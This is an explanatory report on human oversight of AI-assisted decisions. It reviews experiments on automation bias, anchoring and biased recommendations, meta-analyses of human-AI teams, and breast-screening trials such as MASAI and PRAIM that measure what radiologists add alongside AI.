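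Suppose a patient has advanced cancer, and treatment would add about four months of life, most of them in hospital. Two doctors can agree on every probability and still give different advice. If a better model corrects the forecast to three months, they can still disagree about whether those months are worth it.

The table shows what happens to a hospital that passes 100 cases a month to doctors for these reasons.

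| Why a doctor decides (invented numbers) | Current model | Model with half as many errors of judgement | Model with perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges worse | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| The model lacks information | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| No agreed right answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **40** |

Most of the original hundred cases need a good diagnostician. Forty remain even when the model never misjudges the evidence, and most of these need someone who spends time with patients and notices what the record leaves out, which a nurse may do better than the best diagnostician.

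To find out why a model failed, a researcher can add the missing fact to the case file and run the model again. If it now answers correctly, it lacked information. If it still fails, and experts who read the same file agree with one another, its judgement was worse than theirs. If the experts disagree, there may be no agreed answer. Model failures on TASTE probably reflect both poor judgement and the lack of an agreed answer, because people matched the experts' labels often enough to suggest shared standards but differed from them on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

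### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. This is probably because developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a program that passes its tests, but have no comparable signal for a wise choice of project. MAI-DxO's success, the models' poor scores on TASTE and the lack of progress in the November rerun all fit the argument.

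But part of the gap may come from how researchers score open-ended work. If they measure agreement with people, the scores can't show when a model's judgement is better than people's. In *IdeaTaste*, an agent gets no credit for proposing something better than what the field went on to do. In TASTE, a model with better judgement than the experts would lose a point every time it disagreed with them.

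*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by not assuming that the next step a paper's authors chose was correct. It took 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine learning papers and separated choices that agreed with the authors, choices that consistently differed, and choices that were unstable. A model whose choice depends on which option comes first is hardly judging. One that consistently prefers a different next step may have poor taste or may be right, and agreement scores don't distinguish these cases.

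Whether a task can be checked may also depend on how long one is willing to wait. *rTaste* cites evidence that people's judgements of research ideas can change once someone has carried the ideas out. A developer who carried out enough proposals could train a model on the results, but this would be expensive. Diagnosis also has an open-ended part, since no answer key lists the best next question to ask a patient. MAI-DxO still did well by asking questions, because the final diagnosis could be checked. Choosing a treatment is more open-ended than naming a disease, but epocrates suggests that advanced models may now give good second opinions on both.

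A model scoring better on one kind of task than on another doesn't show that people are good at either. The selective labels problem is a good reason to distrust a model's bail recommendations, but it makes judges' accuracy just as hard to establish.

### The strengths that surveys credit to people

Surveys commonly credit people with reading images and text well, handling rare cases, understanding causes, knowing the context and making ethical judgements. The evidence varies a lot from one ability to another.

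There is some evidence that experts still read images better than software, though the margin is small. Of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, only two used a real AI tool and so provide evidence of how well software reads images. In both, clinicians working alone were more accurate than the software by at most four percentage points.

Humans seem to have less of an advantage in reading text. The emergency physicians did worse than o1 when working from written information, and Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok classifiers generally did at least as well when trained on GPT-5.2's labels as when trained on crowdworkers' labels.

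The journal cases contradict the claim about rare diseases, at least for general physicians. Memory of published answers probably doesn't explain the result, because in the 2025 version MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. But a disease that is rare in any one hospital can still be described often in medical journals. Journal cases can't show whether physicians or AI would better handle a problem that nobody has ever described, such as a new kind of scanner fault.

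MAI-DxO's score also counts against the claim about causal knowledge, because naming the cause was part of the task. A diagnosis that named the right general disease but made a major error about its cause scored 3 out of 5, which counted as wrong. Predicting how changing treatment would affect the patient is a different causal question, and the simulation didn't assess treatment.

Context helps mostly by supplying missing information. Neither MAI-DxO nor o1 was tested against a physician who could see the patient, so the results don't show how much a doctor gains from seeing the patient in person.

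Scoring ethical judgement would require an agreed answer, which the cancer patient's choice doesn't have. Researchers can still check whether a model gives the same advice when they reverse the order of the options, and they could give doctors the same test. A doctor whose advice changed with the order would be a poor safeguard against a model with the same fault, though passing the test wouldn't settle who should make the choice.

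## Laboratory experiments on people deciding with AI advice

In laboratory experiments, researchers give people AI advice and record what they decide, which head-to-head tests of experts against models do not show. Two large reviews have pooled such experiments. In both, the average result was augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone, but not synergy, which requires doing better than either people or AI alone. Researchers disagree about how much of that shortfall comes from people and how much from the design of the experiments.

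### Thirty trials and a common scale

A typical trial runs as follows:

1. The participant sees a case, such as a hotel review that may be genuine or fake.
2. The screen also shows the AI's answer, sometimes with a confidence score or an explanation, such as highlighted words.
3. The participant chooses an answer and moves on, without learning whether it was right.

The researchers also measure how well people do without the AI and how well the AI does alone. In a common variant, participants first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and can revise their own. Only this variant records the first answer, which is needed to identify the reliance patterns.

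*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the first of the two reviews. The typical study had one session with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no *outcome feedback*, meaning that participants weren't told the right answer after each case. Participants saw the AI's output from the start in 236 of the 370 comparisons, and only after giving their own first answer in 114.

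Some experiments measure accuracy, others speed or the quality of a text. To pool them, reviewers use *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average):

g = (difference between the averages ÷ pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × (n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

The last factor, in which n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect size in small samples. Suppose 20 people working alone average 70% correct, 20 people with AI average 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The gap is 0.5 standard deviations, the correction is 0.98, and g is 0.49. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher than about 69% of people without it.

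If the participants' scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same five-point gain would have given a g of 0.98. A hospital therefore can't calculate the number of bleeds found from a pooled g alone.

### Fake reviews and birds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. Each experiment had to report results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

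The result can go in either direction even when the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy are the same, as two tasks from one of the pooled papers show.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Assuming participants always kept an answer they shared with the AI, their wrong overrides of the AI on the hotel reviews outnumbered their right ones by 4 per 100. On the birds, right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 17 per 100.

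The same pattern held across the whole collection. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Stubbornness could explain the losses just as well, and it seemed to hold clinicians back in four of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. But it can't explain the gain on the bird task, where participants must have accepted many of the AI's corrections and few of its mistakes.

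The kind of task mattered too. g was −0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes, so its interval is wide (−0.09 to 0.48). Most human oversight is the first kind of task, since an overseer chooses between accepting an output and changing it.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. Randomised comparisons of people, AI and the two together would give them better evidence.

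### The October 2026 update

The 2024 review dealt mostly with older kinds of AI. For the October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 review. The update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
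| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second 2026 figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments. The two intervals overlap widely, and the estimate shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight unusual experiments, so the figure doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI since 2024.

The reported gain over people alone may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard check for missing studies found none. The comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, showed no clear sign of this problem.

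The experiments behind both averages also differ widely in their results. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that chance in sampling participants explains less than 10% of this variation. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular hospital's tool.

People gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task. They also gained more when it explained its answers.

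In a *division of labour*, the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. Software might measure the volume of a bleed, for example, while the surgeon judges whether the patient could survive an operation. The surgeon then does not have to work out which of two competing answers to trust. Experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone than experiments without it (p = 0.005), and better results relative to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (p = 0.031). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if division of labour had no effect.

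The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, with an average of g = 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The update strengthens the case for dividing work this way, which could barely be tested before. But dividing the work can improve the combined result and still leave it worse than that of the better performer, person or AI, working alone. Tasks that divide neatly may also be those where people and AI already have different strengths. Vaccaro and colleagues also didn't correct for the number of features they tested. With ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck is 40%.

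AI agents did nearly all the work of updating the review. Starting from 1,759 records, they followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495, kept 2,403 based on title and abstract, and included 420 after reading further. They then extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The agents can keep updating the review as new experiments appear, but a paper they wrongly reject early on never reaches the later stages.

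Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from a different company check another 30. The second model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. These samples are small, so even with no errors in 30 papers, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one paper in ten. Models from different companies may also misread the same study in the same way.

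The rule that papers must be peer-reviewed and in English leaves out other evidence. Because peer review takes time, many of the included experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

### Feedback and explanations

Berger and colleagues think the pessimistic average from 2024 comes partly from experiments that gave participants no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Berger and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 124 studies of people deciding with AI, of which only six gave feedback.

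They divided the 370 effect sizes by whether participants received feedback and explanations. The intervals below are *credible intervals*, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | g against the better of person and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
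| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all the experiments, feedback was associated with an estimated difference of 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69). Among experiments with explanations, the estimate was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A plausible reason for this is that an explanation can look equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose an AI marks a hotel review as fake and highlights the word "amazing". A participant who is told the correct answer after each review may notice that the AI often marks genuine, enthusiastic reviews as fake, and start overriding it when that word is highlighted. Without feedback, the explanation only makes the AI's answer more persuasive.

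But the evidence for this is correlational, because none of the 74 studies randomized which participants received feedback. Studies with feedback also differed in other ways. They covered tasks such as screening baggage, predicting basketball games and sorting recyclables, and the task may explain the better results. The 24 effect sizes with both feedback and explanations came from only four studies. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each feature from the 2024 review in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. Any one of those features is therefore less likely to explain the difference, but several together, or one that nobody recorded, still could.

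The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero, so even the most favourable row doesn't establish synergy. The clearest result in the table is that explanations without feedback were associated with a loss.

The analysis may understate the effect of learning because most studies report an average over all trials, including the early ones, before participants had learned anything. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants followed a stronger AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

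If feedback does help, some professions can use it more easily than others. A pathologist can often get a laboratory result within days, but many bail decisions can't be checked this way because of the selective labels problem: when a judge detains a defendant, no one observes what the defendant would have done if released.

### What participants could have known

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*: researchers can conclude that people decide badly only if they gave them enough information to decide well. Participants need to know the possible answers, how the researcher will score their choices, and enough about the cases and the AI to work out how likely each answer is to be correct.

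In one of the researchers' invented examples, participants decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They lose $0.50 for booking a flight that is late or turning down one that is on time. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 100 of 1,000 flights are late, it correctly flags 80 late flights and wrongly flags 180 punctual ones. Only 31% of flagged flights are late, so participants should book them anyway. If 500 of the 1,000 flights are late, 80% of flagged flights are late, and participants should turn them down. Someone who ignores the warnings can't tell which case applies, and so can't know whether ignoring them is right.

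Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, participants faced uncertain questions that had right answers, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave at least one group of participants enough information to identify the best choice. Some researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been on other data, although its accuracy differed on the cases in the experiment.

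Scoring decisions by their outcomes can also be unfair to participants who did have the information, because it measures luck along with judgement. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, someone who takes an umbrella has decided well even if the day stays dry.

The objection affects claims about why people fall short much more than it affects the pooled averages. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed randomised experiment can still show that AI advice raised or lowered accuracy. So the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues still holds for the experiments they pooled, where people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone. But the researchers who ran those experiments often can't conclude that participants trusted the AI too much, since a perfectly rational person with the same information might have done no better.

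### Automation bias in emissions tables

An error counts as automation bias only if the person had evidence against the system's output that they could have used. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, built a task that meets this condition. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a sentence giving the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The table and the rules for reading it were on the screen. The researchers had prepared the suggestions attributed to the AI by hand. They scored answers to the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

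To reject a suggested figure, half the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures and left more wrong ones uncorrected, which suggests that people accept a machine's error more readily when correcting it takes work.

However, the second group also left more correct figures alone and was slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%. After adjusting for other differences between participants, there was no clear difference in accuracy. But if the figures were drug doses, accepting a wrong one would usually be worse than querying a right one, so making doctors type a correction could be a mistake.

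A week before the task, some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI more accepted more wrong figures. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about these people may explain the difference. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no consistent effect, and it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

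The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules. This pattern suggests that participants missed errors as much because they were hard to spot as because they deferred to the AI. No group did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

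### Anchoring on a percentage

People can also follow a system's advice partway, through *anchoring*, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first by themselves and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

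The usual measure of the pull is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 10% and settles on 20% has a weight of (20 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.5.

That compromise can reverse a decision. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 30%, the pathologist correctly considered the sample usable at first, but is now wrong after only partly accepting the AI's answer.

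Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. About 7% of the assisted estimates (about 39 of 560, from 28 people and 20 images) moved from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side after incorrect advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

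Giving advice a weight of about half is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good, and the pathologists became more accurate overall with the AI. The harm comes from moving as far towards a bad estimate as towards a good one. About half the AI's estimates in this experiment had substantial errors, so the pathologists would have benefited from being able to tell the good estimates from the bad.

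The 7% figure is also hard to interpret. It is the share of all estimates that were reversed, but a reversal is only possible when the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher. But estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Some pathologists might have changed a right estimate to a wrong one on a second look even without the AI's advice.

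### Discriminatory recommendations

Lawmakers often rely on human overseers to stop a system from discriminating. Few experiments have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) note for hiring.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on decisions made with AI advice in the summer of 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

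One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They followed neither very closely, choosing an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Even so, the advice changed which gender they favoured. They favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one didn't remove the professionals' existing bias by nationality.

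Gaudeul and colleagues also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected choices to the same extent in all three groups. The professionals therefore passed on much of the AI's bias and added their own.

The researchers had told participants about the problem, so it isn't clear that they failed to notice it. They may have had little reason to act on it. Their pay depended on the applicant's performance, not on fairness, and most would have earned more by following either AI all the time. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for oversight, they had the power and knowledge to correct the AI, but perhaps not the intention. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their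 decisions had been right.

People in another experiment, described in *BiasLab* (2026), followed biased advice far more closely. Without AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased AI, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The 90% is the highest rate, not the average, so it doesn't compare directly with the 55%.

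Neither experiment supports relying on a reviewer as the main protection against a biased system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender from the AI's inputs did more for equal treatment of men and women than warning people about it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends measures beyond human checks.

### From a short session to professional work

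All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review came from laboratory or online settings, and participants always had only one task. Professionals differ from most of these participants in skill, motivation and what they know about the case.

Skill and motivation seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found this bias with studies that didn't. Five of the studies that found it recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find it gave experts tasks similar to their usual work, and three more studies of such experts found only weak evidence of the bias.

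Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a military target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsidered their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets were volunteers from one academy and differ from the public in more than their training, so Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training caused the difference.

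Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Rosbach's pathologists still deferred to wrong estimates, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals passed on discrimination. People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Laboratory experiments may also give people too little chance to be useful. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI only information that the professionals also had. This makes the comparison fair, but it rules out broken-leg cases, where a person knows an important fact that the AI doesn't. For example, a loan officer may have just heard that an applicant's employer is closing.

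The stakes also differ from those in practice. The professionals in that experiment earned about five euros on average, and a crowdworker who approves a wrong emissions figure never has to explain it to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A doctor who may have to answer for a missed bleed has a reason to look harder, but has less time to do so with forty other scans to read.

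Rare errors are hard to study in a short session. The Moscow tools missed a bleed in about one scan in 76, so a participant who read 30 such scans would have a 67% chance of seeing no misses. Researchers therefore make the AI wrong much more often, as Beck and colleagues did in four of their seven scored tables. But people may stay alert because the errors are frequent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A short experiment can show which of two screens helps people catch more errors, but it probably overestimates how many they would catch after months with a tool that is nearly always right.

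## Clinical trials of AI with doctors

Breast screening can show how people work with a tool that is nearly always right, which a laboratory session of thirty cases can't. Radiologists read tens of thousands of images from mostly healthy women, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers they missed. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (X-rays of the breast) read either with AI support or by standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

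### One reader or two

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in European screening. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), who reported earlier results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened next:

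- **Score 1 to 7:** one radiologist reads the images.
- **Score 8 or 9:** one radiologist reads them, and the software marks suspicious areas.
- **Score 10:** two radiologists read them, with the same kind of marks.
- **Top of the scale (about 1% of examinations):** two radiologists read them and recall the woman for further tests unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.

The radiologists saw the score from the start but turned on the marks only after reading the images themselves. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early so that radiologists would dismiss doubtful findings more readily where cancer was unlikely, and less readily where it was likely. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together. The software determined how many people looked at an image, much as a deferral rule does, but radiologists made every decision to recall.

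| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers, raised almost no extra false alarms and did 44.2% fewer readings.

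The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to call screening with AI no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result narrowly met that standard. The interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

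### Where the extra cancers came from

The gain in sensitivity is easy to misread because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was about 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without.

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers. Some of the remaining difference of 65 may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers probably have counterparts in the control group that radiologists will find at the next screening round, and others may never have caused harm. Detecting a cancer that would never have caused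 harm is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

The types of cancer found give some reassurance. Radiologists with AI found 58 more invasive cancers of 20 millimetres or less than the control group did, and 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type compared with 6. They found no more of the lowest grade of *in situ* cancer, in which the abnormal cells haven't spread into surrounding tissue. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 found compared with 67 in the control group. Results from the next screening round would help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, since cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

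### What the remaining radiologist adds

Radiologists decided on recalls in both groups of the MASAI trial, so it compares two human-in-the-loop arrangements. It is strong evidence that a screening programme using AI this way can do without the second reader for most women, but it can't show what would happen without the first.

Hernström and colleagues argue that the radiologists' final say was important. The software rated 7.2% of examinations as high-risk, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women. Even among the 655 examinations with the highest scores, they recalled only 38.9%. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have produced many false alarms. But the developers meant that score to trigger a second look, and a programme that let the software decide alone would use a stricter threshold for recall. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't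 show how many cancers such a programme would have missed.

The radiologists used one kind of information that the software lacked, which was the symptoms women reported. These symptoms led to 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group. A lump a woman has felt can justify a recall even if the image looks normal, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. That is a good reason for a doctor to hear about the lump, but the clinic could also use a questionnaire to send such women to a doctor, without anyone rereading the other women's images.

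Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to measuring the remaining reader's contribution because it compared several ways of reading the same examinations. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). For every 1,000 cancers that two radiologists would find, adding one radiologist to the AI would therefore raise the number found from 980 to 1,040, although this difference of about 60 is quite uncertain.

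However, "AI alone" in that study meant that the AI replaced the people who look at examinations first, while radiologists still chose whom to recall. Hernström and colleagues explain that examinations above the AI's threshold went to a meeting of two radiologists, who could see the AI's findings.

### The German programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every examination, whether or not they used AI. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net": if a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

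After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is more of a concern here than in Sweden.

PRAIM was not randomised, so its results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and their worklist showed which examinations it had tagged as normal. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the new software at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. As a result, women more likely to have cancer tended to end up in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the rates differed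 by only 0.4 per 1,000 (6.4 versus 6.0).

Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit during the study and changed their planned analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on which radiologists read them and how the AI tagged them. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but no adjustment can fully replace random assignment. PRAIM is more useful for its variety. It included 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, compared with 16 radiologists and one manufacturer in MASAI. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, which sells the software.

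The safety net also recorded the radiologist's judgement before showing the AI's objection, which most hospital software doesn't do. The warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but a second radiologist was reading the same images and might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the warning in the other 1,156 cases. Longer follow-up is needed to show which of those women had cancer, and therefore how often the radiologists were right to overrule the software.

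### Twenty cancers among the "normal" images

PRAIM comes closest to measuring what a human check adds and how much work it takes. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists still read them all. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers.

That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with 7 in the AI group as a whole. If missed cancers and unnecessary recalls were all that mattered, reading these images would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer were at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would accept that trade, but reading also takes time. Eisemann and colleagues recorded an average reading time of 39 seconds. At that rate, reading every "normal" examination once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer, and the German programme has two readers.

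Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations.

The human contribution could be larger than this if radiologists pay less attention to images tagged "normal". They spent a median of 16 seconds on those images, compared with 30 on images with no tag or warning. The control group allows a rough comparison, because the software scored its images too but the radiologists didn't see the results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when the tag was visible.

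The numbers are small, and the groups depended on radiologists' own choices. The recall rates are also evidence against simple inattention, since radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with a visible "normal" tag (1.2% compared with 1.1%). Still, if the difference is real, a person is a weaker safeguard when they see the software's answer before examining the case themselves.

### Images that no radiologist reads

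A study in Córdoba, Spain, put something like the German calculation into practice. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the study, in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported in March 2026 on two reading strategies in 31,301 women. One was standard reading by two radiologists. In the other, examinations that Transpara rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

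The strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000, or about six more false alarms for each additional cancer. The extra recalls presumably came from the images that radiologists still read, since an examination cleared by the software doesn't lead to a recall. The strategy removed readers from some images and gave them AI support on others, so the overall result doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

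Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast from many X-rays.

In September 2026, Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (TechRepublic, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*, 2026). At least one radiologist must read each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. TechRepublic presents PRAIM as part of the evidence behind the certification. But radiologists read every image in PRAIM, so its evidence for leaving some unread comes from the calculation made afterwards.

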